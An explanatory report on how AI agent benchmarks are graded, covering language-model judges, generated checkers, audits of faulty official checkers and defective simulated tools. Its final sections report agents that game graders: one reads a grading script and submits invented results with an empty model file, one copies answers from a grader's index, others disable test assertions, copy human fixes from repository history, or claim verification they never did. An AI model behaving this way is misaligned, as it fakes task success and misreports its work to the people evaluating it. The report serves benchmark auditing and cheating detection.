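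Peng and colleagues removed requirements that depended on personal preference or lacked the evidence needed for a decision, so their scores apply to questions with definite answers. Judges do much worse on questions of taste. In *TripScore*, the best judge matched the experts' choice between two passing itineraries only about 60% of the time.

A language-model judge is also less reliable than code for checking arithmetic. *TravelEval* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan by Gemini 2.0 Flash for a trip with a budget of 3,000 yuan. The plan gave its total cost as 2,930 yuan, but its items added up to 5,420, and the flights alone cost 4,000. The benchmark's plan format includes a field where the agent states whether the plan is within budget. A judge that relied on that field or on the stated total would approve the plan, but a few lines of code that add up the items would reject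 it. In another case, GPT-4o reported a cost exactly equal to the budget but left out three days of a seven-day trip, an omission that a count of the days would catch.

### Checkers that language models write

Hand-written rules take skill and time, and most real tasks come without any. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a coding agent can write them. The agent writes a checker from the task and the starting state of its environment, without seeing a correct solution or any attempts. The researchers then run the checker on attempts that the benchmark's official checker has already graded. They use only tasks and attempts whose official verdicts passed a set of checks, including hand review of suspicious verdicts.

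Zhang and colleagues compare seven ordinary coding harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, with their own, Veritas. It adds three things to an existing harness called OpenCode:

- An evidence header lists what the checker will be able to read, such as the conversation or the database before and after. If the database can settle a question, it overrides the conversation, because an agent can write that it cancelled a booking without doing so.
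- A library of 19,603 rules covers finance, law, airlines and banking. It supplies obligations that the task leaves unstated, and the agent looks up those that apply.
- Nine authoring principles tell the agent to check required outcomes, to accept correct work in any form, to fail attempts that only claim success, and always to deliver a working file.

The researchers measure agreement with the official verdicts using Cohen's kappa, which discounts the matches that two checkers would reach by luck. Let $A$ be the share of attempts on which they agree, and let $x$ and $y$ be the shares that the generated and official checkers pass. The agreement to expect from luck alone is

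$$C = xy + (1-x)(1-y)$$

Kappa is the actual gain over this level, as a share of the largest possible gain:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C}$$

Suppose the official checker and another checker each pass 40 of 100 attempts. The agreement expected by chance is then 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. If they agree on 90 attempts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.79, and if they agree on 87, it is 0.73. A checker that fails everything would agree with the official one on 60 attempts but have a kappa of 0. Zhang and colleagues count a missing verdict as a wrong one.

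| Benchmark | Best ordinary harness | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (code fixes) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.47 | 0.55 |

All of these results use the same model, GLM-5.2. Veritas's lead on τ²-bench is smaller than it looks, because two runs of Claude Code, the best ordinary harness there, differed by 0.083. The researchers also developed Veritas on tasks from τ²-bench and SWE-bench, so its lead on the two terminal benchmarks, which they added after finalizing the design, is better evidence. With GPT-5.6-sol, however, OpenAI's Codex harness beat Veritas on all three benchmarks with reported results.

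Removing parts of Veritas had larger effects. Without the rule library, kappa on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.47. Without the authoring principles, it fell to 0.25 because the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work. Plain OpenCode reached 0.56, so giving an agent more information can make its checkers worse.

One booking task shows how the library helps. A silver member wanted to use her full free baggage allowance on a basic-economy flight. The airline gives silver members one free bag, but the agent writing the checker couldn't see that policy. Plain Claude Code assumed that basic economy included no free bags, so its checker rejected a correct booking. With the three additions, Claude Code found a rule linking the allowance to membership, and its checker accepted the booking.

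Generated checkers err mainly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench, those from Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, but rejected 97% of attempts that did nothing and 89% of wrong attempts made by cutting or corrupting a correct one. Official checkers more often accept wrong work, according to an audit by the same researchers. This is probably because people who write official checkers usually have a correct solution to test them on and notice if the checker rejects it, while the coding agent that wrote the checkers in this experiment had no such solution.

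### Why generated checkers reject valid work

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *VerifierBench*, using 19 models and 222 tasks from six benchmarks. The 4,993 test cases include reference solutions, valid alternatives, ordinary errors and deliberate attacks on the checker. Three of the researchers also worked on Veritas, so the two studies are not fully independent.

Every model's checkers were better at rejecting invalid solutions (79.2% to 96.3%) than at accepting valid ones (21.1% to 70.2%). GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, with a $J$ of 0.62. Its checkers accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. Averaged over the models, checkers accepted 79.2% of valid solutions when they only had to inspect tool calls, 40.2% when they graded code, and 27.7% when they had to examine an agent's interactions or the resulting state.

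Most of the errors came from checkers that failed every solution to their task, valid or not, rather than from generated checkers being too strict in general, as these averages suggest. The checkers that failed everything caused 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejects in the records that Yin and colleagues analysed. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, they made up about a third of all the checkers, and the rest seldom rejected valid work. Running one known correct solution through each checker would therefore expose most of the problem, where such a solution exists.

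Yin and colleagues traced the false rejections of 16 checkers to conditions that the tasks did not impose. One banking checker's list of permitted tools omitted a harmless query about a customer's past disputes, which the task allowed. The checker treated the query as a forbidden change and rejected all nine valid solutions. A retail checker identified office items by keywords that did not include "Headphones", so it counted two items instead of three and also rejected all nine valid solutions.

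The agents had tested their checkers before submitting them. For eight of the 16, the tests used only solutions that already met the unnecessary condition. If a checker wrongly forbids changes to certain files, for example, testing it on a fix to a different file won't reveal the mistake. Testing more invalid solutions won't either, since the checker should reject those anyway. For the other eight, the agent never got its checker to pass a valid solution and said so in its final response. Yin and colleagues chose these 16 to explain known failures, so the even split does not show how common each cause is.

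More reasoning brought little improvement. At high effort, GPT-6 Astra often used up its 20 permitted test runs, in many cases before it had written the checker. Yin and colleagues suggest saving some runs for testing the final version and trying solutions that differ in ways the task permits, but they did not test whether this works.

### Dividing the work between rules and judges

Many evaluations combine rules with a language-model judge. The rules check what a program can count or look up, such as costs, dates and the state of a database, and the judge decides questions of meaning, such as whether a museum visit suits a small child. The rules can run first, as in *TripScore*, to save the cost of judging plans that have already failed.

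The benefit of using both graders comes from giving them different questions. Suppose the rule checker and the judge from MATH-500 grade the same answers and make independent errors. Either way of combining them then gives a lower $J$ than the rule checker's 0.90. If an answer has to satisfy both, no wrong answer passes, but false rejects rise to 25% and $J$ falls to 0.75. If satisfying either is enough, false rejects fall to 2%, but false accepts rise to 34% and $J$ falls to 0.65.

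In the support-desk experiment, adding the eight rules to the step-by-step judge would have caught only two more of the 300 faults. Most of the faults still uncaught were invented promises, which the rules did not cover and the judge usually missed. Separately checking whether the evidence supports each statement in the reply would address that gap more directly than adding another grader of the same steps.

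Written criteria make the judge's decisions more reliable. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a judge with a list of subgoals agreed with a human rater at a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. In *iPrefBench* (2026), the judge agreed with human annotators on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 runs of phone-operating agents, with a kappa of 0.89. But a judge can still get arithmetic wrong when its instructions are clear. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge whose instructions allowed numerical errors of up to 5%, and on 100 of 500 tasks it rejected values that were only 4% off.

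A judge can also show where a run went wrong. *Catching One in Five* (2026) notes that comparing database states avoids the problem of a judge missing defects, but cannot locate the failure. Mohammadi's step-by-step judge identified the exact faulty step for 84% of the faults it detected. The eight rules did so for every fault they detected, so a script that inspects the steps can also locate failures.

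A hand-written rule takes labour at the start and then costs almost nothing to run. A generated checker also costs the most at the start. On τ²-bench, Veritas used about 1.7 million input tokens and 43,000 output tokens per task, although over 90% of the input was cached, which usually makes it much cheaper. A judge costs money for every attempt. The coding records used by Peng and colleagues average 49,400 tokens, so a judge reading them would use as much input as Veritas after about 34 attempts at the same task. With short itineraries, it would take many more attempts to reach that amount.

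Few methods reduce both a judge's cost and its errors. Peng and colleagues found that putting several requirements in one prompt saves money but lowers accuracy, and that majority voting improves accuracy with diminishing returns. In Mohammadi's experiment, three votes cost more and brought no measurable gain. Different judges also tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

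Anyone who uses a judge on a new kind of task also needs human labels to find out how often the judge is wrong. Peng and colleagues spent about 500 hours of skilled work on their labels, or 12 minutes per requirement, including getting a second opinion and settling disagreements.

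## Audits of published checkers

The studies of generated checkers treated the verdicts of the official checkers that come with each benchmark as correct. Official checkers make mistakes too, and since 2025 several research groups have looked for them. Some run candidate solutions of known quality through a checker and look for wrong verdicts. Others review real agents' runs that a checker has already graded.

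### The agent that did nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned known faults in agent benchmarks into a list of questions, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The one-page version, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1*, has 43 questions in three parts. The first covers task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark should measure. Impossible tasks and tasks with shortcuts are not valid in this sense. The second part, outcome validity, covers grading, and most of its questions depend on the method the checker uses. The third covers what the benchmark's makers report.

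| Part of the checklist | Main questions |
|---|---|
| Task validity | Does each run start in a clean environment, with no access to the answers? Does the environment stay the same over time? Has someone verified the reference answers and shown that every task is solvable? |
| Outcome validity, string matching | Does the checker accept equivalent wording? Does it reject a reply that lists every possible answer? Is the answer hard to guess? |
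| Outcome validity, program tests | Has someone verified the tests and measured how much of the code they cover? |
| Outcome validity, comparison of end states | Does the reference include every state that a successful agent could leave? Does the checker also look at what should not have changed? Could a trivial change produce the right state? |
| Outcome validity, LLM judge | How accurate and consistent is the judge, and can an agent manipulate it? |
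| Reporting | Do the makers give error margins, human scores and the scores of trivial agents? |

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. They found that seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

Their best-known example is τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. The checker compares the final database with the correct one and, on some tasks, looks for required text in the agent's replies. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, sees the fare type and refuses without changing anything, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. If the task also has no required text, an agent that quits immediately passes too.

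Deliberately impossible requests like this make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, so those are the do-nothing agent's scores. An agent built on GPT-4o scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%. A "spamming" agent that outputs all the data scores slightly higher than the do-nothing agent, at 40% and 9.6%, because a few more tasks require only text that appears somewhere in the database.

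Impossible requests test whether an agent will wrongly issue a refund, but they make the overall score hard to interpret. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 airline tasks, including the 38 that an agent that does nothing would pass. It has then completed 22 of the other 62, or 35%.

This fault involves both kinds of validity. Zhu and colleagues introduce it as a failure of task validity, because an idle agent can pass without knowing the ticket rules. But the checklist questions it fails are on the list for outcome validity, because the checker does not test whether the agent refused.

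They repaired CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack web applications, but did not repair τ-bench. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right. The checker only looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even where it would never run. This flaw had inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. In another attack, the agent has to make the application contact an outside server, but agents could contact the server directly and still pass. Closing that route cut their success rate by another 10%.

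In March 2026, τ-bench's developers published a release of its successor, τ²-bench, with "task quality" in the title. Zhang and colleagues, who cite that release, still found 23 airline tasks on which an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

### Near misses on τ²-bench

Zhang and colleagues needed reliable official verdicts to measure the checkers that Veritas wrote, so they first audited the official checkers. For each of the 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, a program built candidate runs from the benchmark's list of correct actions. A checker should pass the reference run, which performs every listed action, and an equivalent run, which adds something harmless such as an extra look-up. It should fail an empty run and a near miss, which leaves out one action or slightly changes one value.

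They used a task's verdicts only if the task cleared five gates:

1. The official checker accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some candidates and rejects others, which rules out a checker that always gives the same verdict.
3. If the auditors delete one of the checker's tests, the verdict on at least one candidate changes.
4. A person examines every unexpected verdict and decides whether the candidate or the checker is at fault.
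5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

The third gate tests the candidates as much as the checker. If an auditor deletes the budget rule from a travel checker and no verdict changes, then no candidate plan failed only because it was over budget, and the audit provides no evidence about that rule.

| Result on τ²-bench | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The checker judges all the candidates correctly ("full power") | 89 |
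| It rejects the empty run but accepts at least one near miss | 33 |
| The empty run passes the database comparison | 24 |

The checker lacked full power on 57 of the 146 tasks (39%). On the 33 tasks in the middle row, it caught an average of 53% of the near misses. It did not reject an equivalent on any task, so it erred only by being too lenient.

One banking task shows how the checker handles a near miss. A customer, Yuki Nakamura, asks whether her spending qualifies her for a rebate on her credit card's annual fee. The agent must confirm her identity, look up her transactions and tell her that she qualifies. By the end, the database should also contain her application for a different card. To create the near miss, the researchers removed the call that logs the identity check, along with its result. The customer still gives her date of birth and address in the conversation, and the application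 is unchanged. But the final database has no new verification record, so the official checker rejects the run.

If the agent skipped the transaction look-up instead, a database comparison could not detect the omission, because a look-up doesn't change the database. The checker would detect it only if it also tested for expected calls or for information that the agent could get only from the look-up. On a task with neither test, an agent could pass by guessing that the customer qualifies. An auditor who cares only about results might accept that, but a bank that requires its staff to check the transactions would not.

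### Telling bad candidates from bad checkers

The hand review in the fourth gate can change an audit's result considerably. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Zhang and colleagues cut short the reference solutions or corrupted their output. The official tests accepted 44 of these damaged candidates. The review found that 34 of them still met every requirement, in some cases because the cut had removed only a printed message, and that the other 10 were real false accepts. On TB-Science, which covers scientific computing, only 5 of the 46 accepted candidates were real false accepts. Without the review, the audit would have counted more than four times as many false accepts as there were on Terminal-Bench, and more than nine times as many on TB-Science.

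The 10 false accepts came from six tasks. Zhang and colleagues list this as six of 66 tasks audited (9%), but they had to exclude 33 of those, mostly because the reference solution failed in their environment. Of the 33 tasks they could test, 18% had a confirmed defect.

Researchers had a language model read about 43,000 lines of checker code for Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, and report suspected defects. It reported 723, of which 158 survived a second model's attempts to refute them. The researchers built and ran counterexamples for 70 of these, confirming 36 defects and refuting two. One counterexample failed to run, and the other 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution itself did not get full marks. The confirmed defects affected 27 of the 82 tasks.

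One of these checkers graded a data-processing task by comparing five totals. It didn't check which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer". Another was too strict and gave zero to standard syntax for SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on computing clusters. Of the 158 suspected defects that survived, 91 made a checker too lenient and 29 made it too strict.

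The researchers judged that DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, had the strongest checkers they examined. Yet on 36 of 106 tasks, they could remove a whole block of changes from the reference patch and the patch would still get full marks.

### SWE-bench from 2024 to 2026

SWE-bench has been audited and repaired more often than most benchmarks. In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks for OpenAI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers flagged 61.1% of these tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening discarded 68.3% overall. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024).

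Tests can also be too weak. Zhu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, where a curve-fitting function mishandled missing values. The project's test deleted the same five rows from both the x and the y column and checked that the function still worked. One agent's patch removed missing values from each column separately and stopped with an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passed because the columns in the test had the same length. A user with a gap in only one column would get an error instead of a curve. If each column had one gap in a different row, the lengths would match and the patch could pair values that don't belong together.

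A year after the release, another audit found that the tests for 26 of the 500 tasks (5.2%) accepted wrong patches. According to Zhu and colleagues, the errors inflated agents' scores by only about 2% but put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order. These counts cover only patches that fail to fix the reported problem, which is a narrower standard than a maintainer would apply.

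Gupta and Joshi cite a later study that used a program to search for such patches. The program wrote a patch known to be wrong and revised it until the patch passed the tests or the program stopped. It succeeded on 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled, and on 18.4% at the first attempt. On R2E-Gym, another set of coding tasks, it succeeded on at least 25.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested SWE-bench Verified, but with much cruder wrong patches, made by deleting one added line from the human patch. This was possible on 131 of the 140 tasks they tried. The tests rejected every such patch on the 138 tasks with stable verdicts. Across the audits, the share of tasks whose tests were found to accept a wrong patch ranges from zero to more than a quarter, largely because the auditors put different amounts of effort into making the patches. A checker that catches every crude error may still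 miss plausible ones, and a capable agent's errors are more likely to be plausible.

False rejects emerged next, although the 2024 screening had tried to remove them. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining tasks were hard or faulty. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's review of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. In one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests covered three issues, but the description given to the agent mentioned only one.

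Multiplying the two percentages gives at least 16% of the whole benchmark. If the tests for those tasks rejected every correct solution, an agent that solved all 500 tasks would score at most 84%, not far above the best score at the time. The true ceiling is less definite, because a solution can match a strict test by luck or memorization. OpenAI also found that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, with tasks and solutions appearing in models' training data. A model that has memorized the human patch can pass a test for something that isn't in the task description, so passing may reflect memorization rather than skill.

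OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), by the software company Hyrax, reported that the audit covered 731 public tasks and that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Scale AI released a second version of the benchmark in September 2026.

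### Correct work marked as failure

OpenAI reviewed tasks that models often failed, so its 59.4% does not apply to the rest of the benchmark. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, a study of agents that operate websites and desktop programs, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead sampled 150 individual public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They replayed each run from the agent's recorded reasoning, actions and screenshots.

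GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model reviewed every run independently. They disagreed on 74 runs, either about the verdict or about why the agent had failed. Two groups of people then reviewed those 74 runs and 30 others without seeing the models' answers. For the remaining 46 runs, the final label is the one the two models agreed on.

The verdict was wrong for 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%, 95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 of these cases, the agent had completed the task and the checker rejected it. In the other 7, the task was broken, so the run provided no evidence about the agent.

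| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Task completed | Task broken | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop programs) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites, with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (office workflows) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |

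On WebArena, one agent correctly listed five book recommendations and still failed. An OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. On AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat encountered a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block programs. The differences between benchmarks are uncertain because each had so few runs. Even WorkArena's zero out of 24 is compatible with a true rate of about 14%.

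The 15.3% is a share of recorded failures, while the false-reject rate $r$ is a share of good outputs, so the two can differ widely. Experts who reviewed runs from the collection that supplied Dong and colleagues' WebArena sample found that the rules passed only 53.8% of successful runs, which makes $r$ about 46%. Both this figure and the 21.7% can be right. Suppose 37 of 100 runs succeed, and the rules pass 20 of them and reject 17. If the rules also reject the 63 runs that really failed, there are 80 recorded failures, of which 17, or 21%, are wrong.

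These replays also show the limits of a checklist. Based on the benchmarks' own papers, Zhu and colleagues had judged that OSWorld accepts every successful end state and that WebArena accepts equivalent wording. But Dong and colleagues found that OSWorld's checkers missed valid alternative solutions and that WebArena's answer matching rejected acceptable replies.

Zhu and colleagues found a different source of false rejects in OSWorld. Thirteen of its 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because the checker relied on details of live websites that had since changed. They estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, they appear to have assumed that the agent would have passed all 13.

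### Defects that developers found in their own checkers

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the defects they found while building and auditing their benchmark, ReviveBench. Agents in the benchmark repair scientific software that no longer runs or write engineering programs from public specifications. Of the 28 defects in its checkers, 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers at first blamed the model in all but one case.

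Some thresholds were impossible to meet. The researchers found these by solving each case with the method that the specification required agents to use and measuring the error. Four tolerances were stricter than that method could achieve, and the researchers deleted one case.

They found other defects because several models gave the same "wrong" answer. Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which used a scale factor that the specification never defined. But agreement between models is only a clue. In another case, four programs agreed on a number that differed from the reference, which was correct. The researchers' code measured the area of a self-intersecting shape in two places but repaired the shape first in only one of them.

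Reference answers generated by a program need an independent test, because rerunning the program would only repeat its errors. One such program recorded events one step later than it should have, contradicting an example in its specification. The researchers noticed only when three models produced identical logs that placed the events one step earlier.

One of the false accepts came from a rule that passed a program if it got at least 90% of cases right. With 13 circuit designs, a program could pass with 12 correct, even though the checker had proved the other circuit wrong.

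The other was in a task to write a program that simulates fluid flow. Such a program normally divides space into a grid and calculates the flow in each cell. One model's 134-line program had no grid. It evaluated solutions printed in the specification and reported zero divergence, a measure of error that should be close to zero in an accurate simulation. The checker used the reported value instead of calculating its own. When Liu and colleagues renamed one output field without changing the calculations, the program passed every check. They withdrew an earlier claim that the task showed an ability to write real solvers. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but the score was not evidence that they had.

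How an auditor searches strongly affects which kind of error turns up, so the ratio of 24 to two does not mean that checkers are usually too strict. Developers investigate when a strong model fails an easy case, but a false accept looks like a success and attracts little attention. Zhang and colleagues deliberately fed wrong work to official checkers and found mostly leniency.

### Tools that report changes they never made

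A checker can apply its rules correctly and still be wrong if the benchmark's simulated tools give it false information. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared the descriptions of 34 tools in four benchmarks with what the tools' code does. All 34 are supposed to change something, such as a booking or a medical record. The researchers confirmed that seven tools had defects and that one grader relied on a tool's false report.

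That grader belongs to MedAgentBench, which simulates an electronic health record. When an agent submits a new entry, the tool returns a message that the request was accepted and "executed successfully", but no code writes the entry, so an agent that looked up the record afterwards would not find it. The developers disclosed this simplification in their paper, but not in anything the agent reads. The grader then treats the message as evidence that the agent made the change. In the original paper, success rates on tasks of this kind ranged from 0% to 71.33%. These rates measure whether agents sent a request with the right content, which is useful to know, but no record changed in any of those runs.

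In τ²-bench, a tool for a phone company adds mobile data to a customer's line. According to its description, the line must be active, but the code that should enforce this is disabled. In a test call, the tool added 40 gigabytes to a suspended line and created an $80 bill.

Bellibatlu and colleagues then examined in three steps how this affects scores. A task is exposed if its checker reads data that the defective tool can affect, and 1,135 of the 2,285 phone-company tasks are exposed. A run reaches the defect if the agent adds data to a line that isn't active. None of the five reference solutions the researchers replayed did this. A verdict changes if the checker would have returned a different one with a correct tool.

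To test that last step, the researchers altered the reference solutions of 1,120 tasks so that the agent suspends the line, adds the data and then reactivates it. The checker passed all 1,120 runs. After they repaired the tool, the checker failed all 1,120. The checker therefore rewards the forbidden action on these paths, but 1,120 is the number of tasks whose reference solution uses the tool, not an estimate of how many scores are wrong.

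The researchers covered every tool that changes data only for AgentDojo, a benchmark about the security of tool-using agents. At least five of those 25 tools did not work as described. One is supposed to remove a cancelled event from the calendar, but the event still appears. The true number may be higher, because the researchers' method missed most of the defects they planted to test it.

### How often agents meet a defect

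An auditor can prove that a checker has a defect by constructing one wrong output that passes. This test does not measure how much the defect changes an agent's score, because that depends on how often the agent produces such outputs.

On τ²-bench, the checker accepts at least one near miss on 33 of the 146 tasks (23%). These defects could therefore raise an agent's score by anywhere from 0 to 23 percentage points, depending on how often the agent produces near misses that the checker accepts. Suppose that 10% of its attempts at these 33 tasks are near misses like the ones Zhang and colleagues built. The checker accepts about 47% of those, which would add about one percentage point to the score (0.23 × 0.10 × 0.47 ≈ 0.01). Zhang and colleagues point out that real attempts may be harder to judge than constructed ones. The frequency of near misses can also change, particularly if an agent deliberately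 looks for near misses that the checker will accept.

Replaying real runs shows how often a checker errs, but only on the runs in the sample. Dong and colleagues replayed only failed runs, so their audit can't detect false accepts, and newer agents may fail in different ways from the ones they sampled. Raising the sampled agents' scores to correct for false rejects could make the scores less accurate, because any false accepts would still be counted. An auditor who wants both error rates has to review passing runs as well.

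## Agents that earn a pass without doing the task

Auditors build wrong outputs to learn which ones a checker accepts. An agent can produce the same outputs, and if it has a command line, a file system or a network connection, it may also reach the grading program or a copy of the answers. Gaming means passing through a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task. Such a pass is no evidence of ability, even if every rule in the checker worked as written.

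### Missing rules, exposed graders and leaked answers

A missing rule leaves part of the task untested. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, describe an agent that had to write a script to diagnose hard disks. The agent's script ignored the diagnostic data and reported each disk as healthy or failing based on its file name, and the checker passed it.

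A grader is exposed if the agent can read or alter it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task to prepare data, train a model and report its performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and worked out that the script never loaded the trained model. It then passed by submitting invented performance figures and an empty model file. The pass also depended on a missing rule, since a script that loaded the model would have rejected the empty file.

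An agent can copy a leaked answer instead of working it out. In another of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to report certain record numbers from a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 listed the files in the task folder, found an index meant for the grader, and copied the numbers from it. This took two tool calls, while an honest solution takes about eight. Because the output was correct, no rule about the output could have detected the copying.

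The repairs differ too. Adding a test fixes a missing rule, moving the grader out of the agent's reach fixes an exposed grader, and removing the answer or the route to it fixes a leak. On TravelPlanner, an agent can only call search tools and return text, so it cannot alter the grader. Missing rules are the larger risk there, as with the Ithaca itinerary. Research on gaming has mostly covered code, security and command-line tasks, where agents have much more freedom.

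### Cheating in a standards institute's records

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman published a review of past agent evaluations at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how language models scored each transcript against a list of known ways to cheat on the relevant benchmark. The list included examples of what did and didn't count as cheating, and an "other" category for anything new.

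The review defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its makers implemented it, and divides it into two categories. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that improperly reveals the solution, as with the leaked answers described above. In grader gaming, the model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, either by taking advantage of a missing rule or by interfering with the grader.

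| Benchmark | What agents did | Category | Runs that succeeded by cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security challenges) | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled assertion checks so that unit tests passed | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
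| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server with a generic attack instead of using the vulnerability in question | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These rates are shares of all runs, not just the passing ones. If a quarter of the runs on CVE-Bench passed, for example, cheating would account for at least 19% of the passes. The rates are lower bounds and describe the models CAISI had tested by November 2025.

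### Unearned passes and the question of intent

Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) studied much newer models and looked only at passes. Their paper, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the agent's solution doesn't reflect the ability the task should test.

A script first flagged suspicious actions, such as searching a code repository's history, connecting to outside hosts, or accessing files that the grader uses. A language-model judge then read the run, the submission and the checker's output, and labelled the pass as legitimate, unearned, or an unearned violation. A second judge tried to overturn that label, and another model settled any disagreement. These last two steps changed the label in 7.9% of cases.

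A violation requires evidence of a concrete bypass or misrepresentation, a deliberate choice to use it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and a connection to the grade. In one confirmed violation, an agent that was supposed to write tests fetched the project's own published test file, asked for its text verbatim, and reproduced the expected values. In another, the task gave the first six characters of the answer, and the agent invented a constant that made its calculation produce a result beginning with those characters.

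Other agents got passes they hadn't earned but showed no sign of trying to fool the grader. One wrote all seven tests its task asked for, and they all worked, but it put them in a new file instead of the existing one the requirements named. The checker had no effective rule about the file. Another agent opened a web page that returned only an introductory sentence, then said it had verified everything and that the article ranked a painting seventeenth. It had probably made this up, but Luo and colleagues found no evidence that it was trying to exploit a weakness in the grading.

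An agent can pass without doing the task because it looked for weak rules or because its mistakes happened to satisfy them. Both passes are false accepts, but the cause matters for predicting later scores, because an agent that looks for weak rules can satisfy them far more often.

Judging intent from a transcript is difficult. In Thaman's study, models that show their reasoning gave an explicit rationale in 72% of exploit episodes, but they usually presented the shortcut as ordinary efficiency. Two of the Scale AI researchers labelled 39 runs by hand and agreed on whether the pass was earned for 34 of them (87%). Cohen's kappa was only 0.25, because both put most runs in the same category and would have agreed on about 83% by chance. The automatic labels matched theirs on all 31 runs where the two agreed on the full three-way label, but that leaves out the runs that people found hard.

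### Violation rates on SWE-bench Pro

Luo and colleagues compared models from the same company on tasks that all the models had passed, although the newest models had passed fewer tasks. They counted a task as a violation for a model if any of that model's passing attempts at it was a violation.

| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
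| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

In most violations, the agent read the human fix in the repository's history. The same models did this much less often where it was harder or less useful. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the rates were 12.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.5% for Fable 5.

Luo and colleagues don't conclude from the last row for each company that the newest models behave better, because they took the runs as they found them, and access to the repository's history and the internet may have differed between models. Changes in which tasks a model passed explain only a little of the fall in violations. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 still had violations on 67%.

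Fable 5 had violations on 24 of those 36 tasks and Fable 5.1 on only four, so Fable 5.1 passed at least 20 of the 24 without a confirmed violation. Fable 5 may well have been able to solve many of them without copying too. But Fable 5.1 failed the other 13 tasks in the comparison, and Fable 5 had violations on 12 of those. A pass earned with a copied solution therefore doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the task itself.

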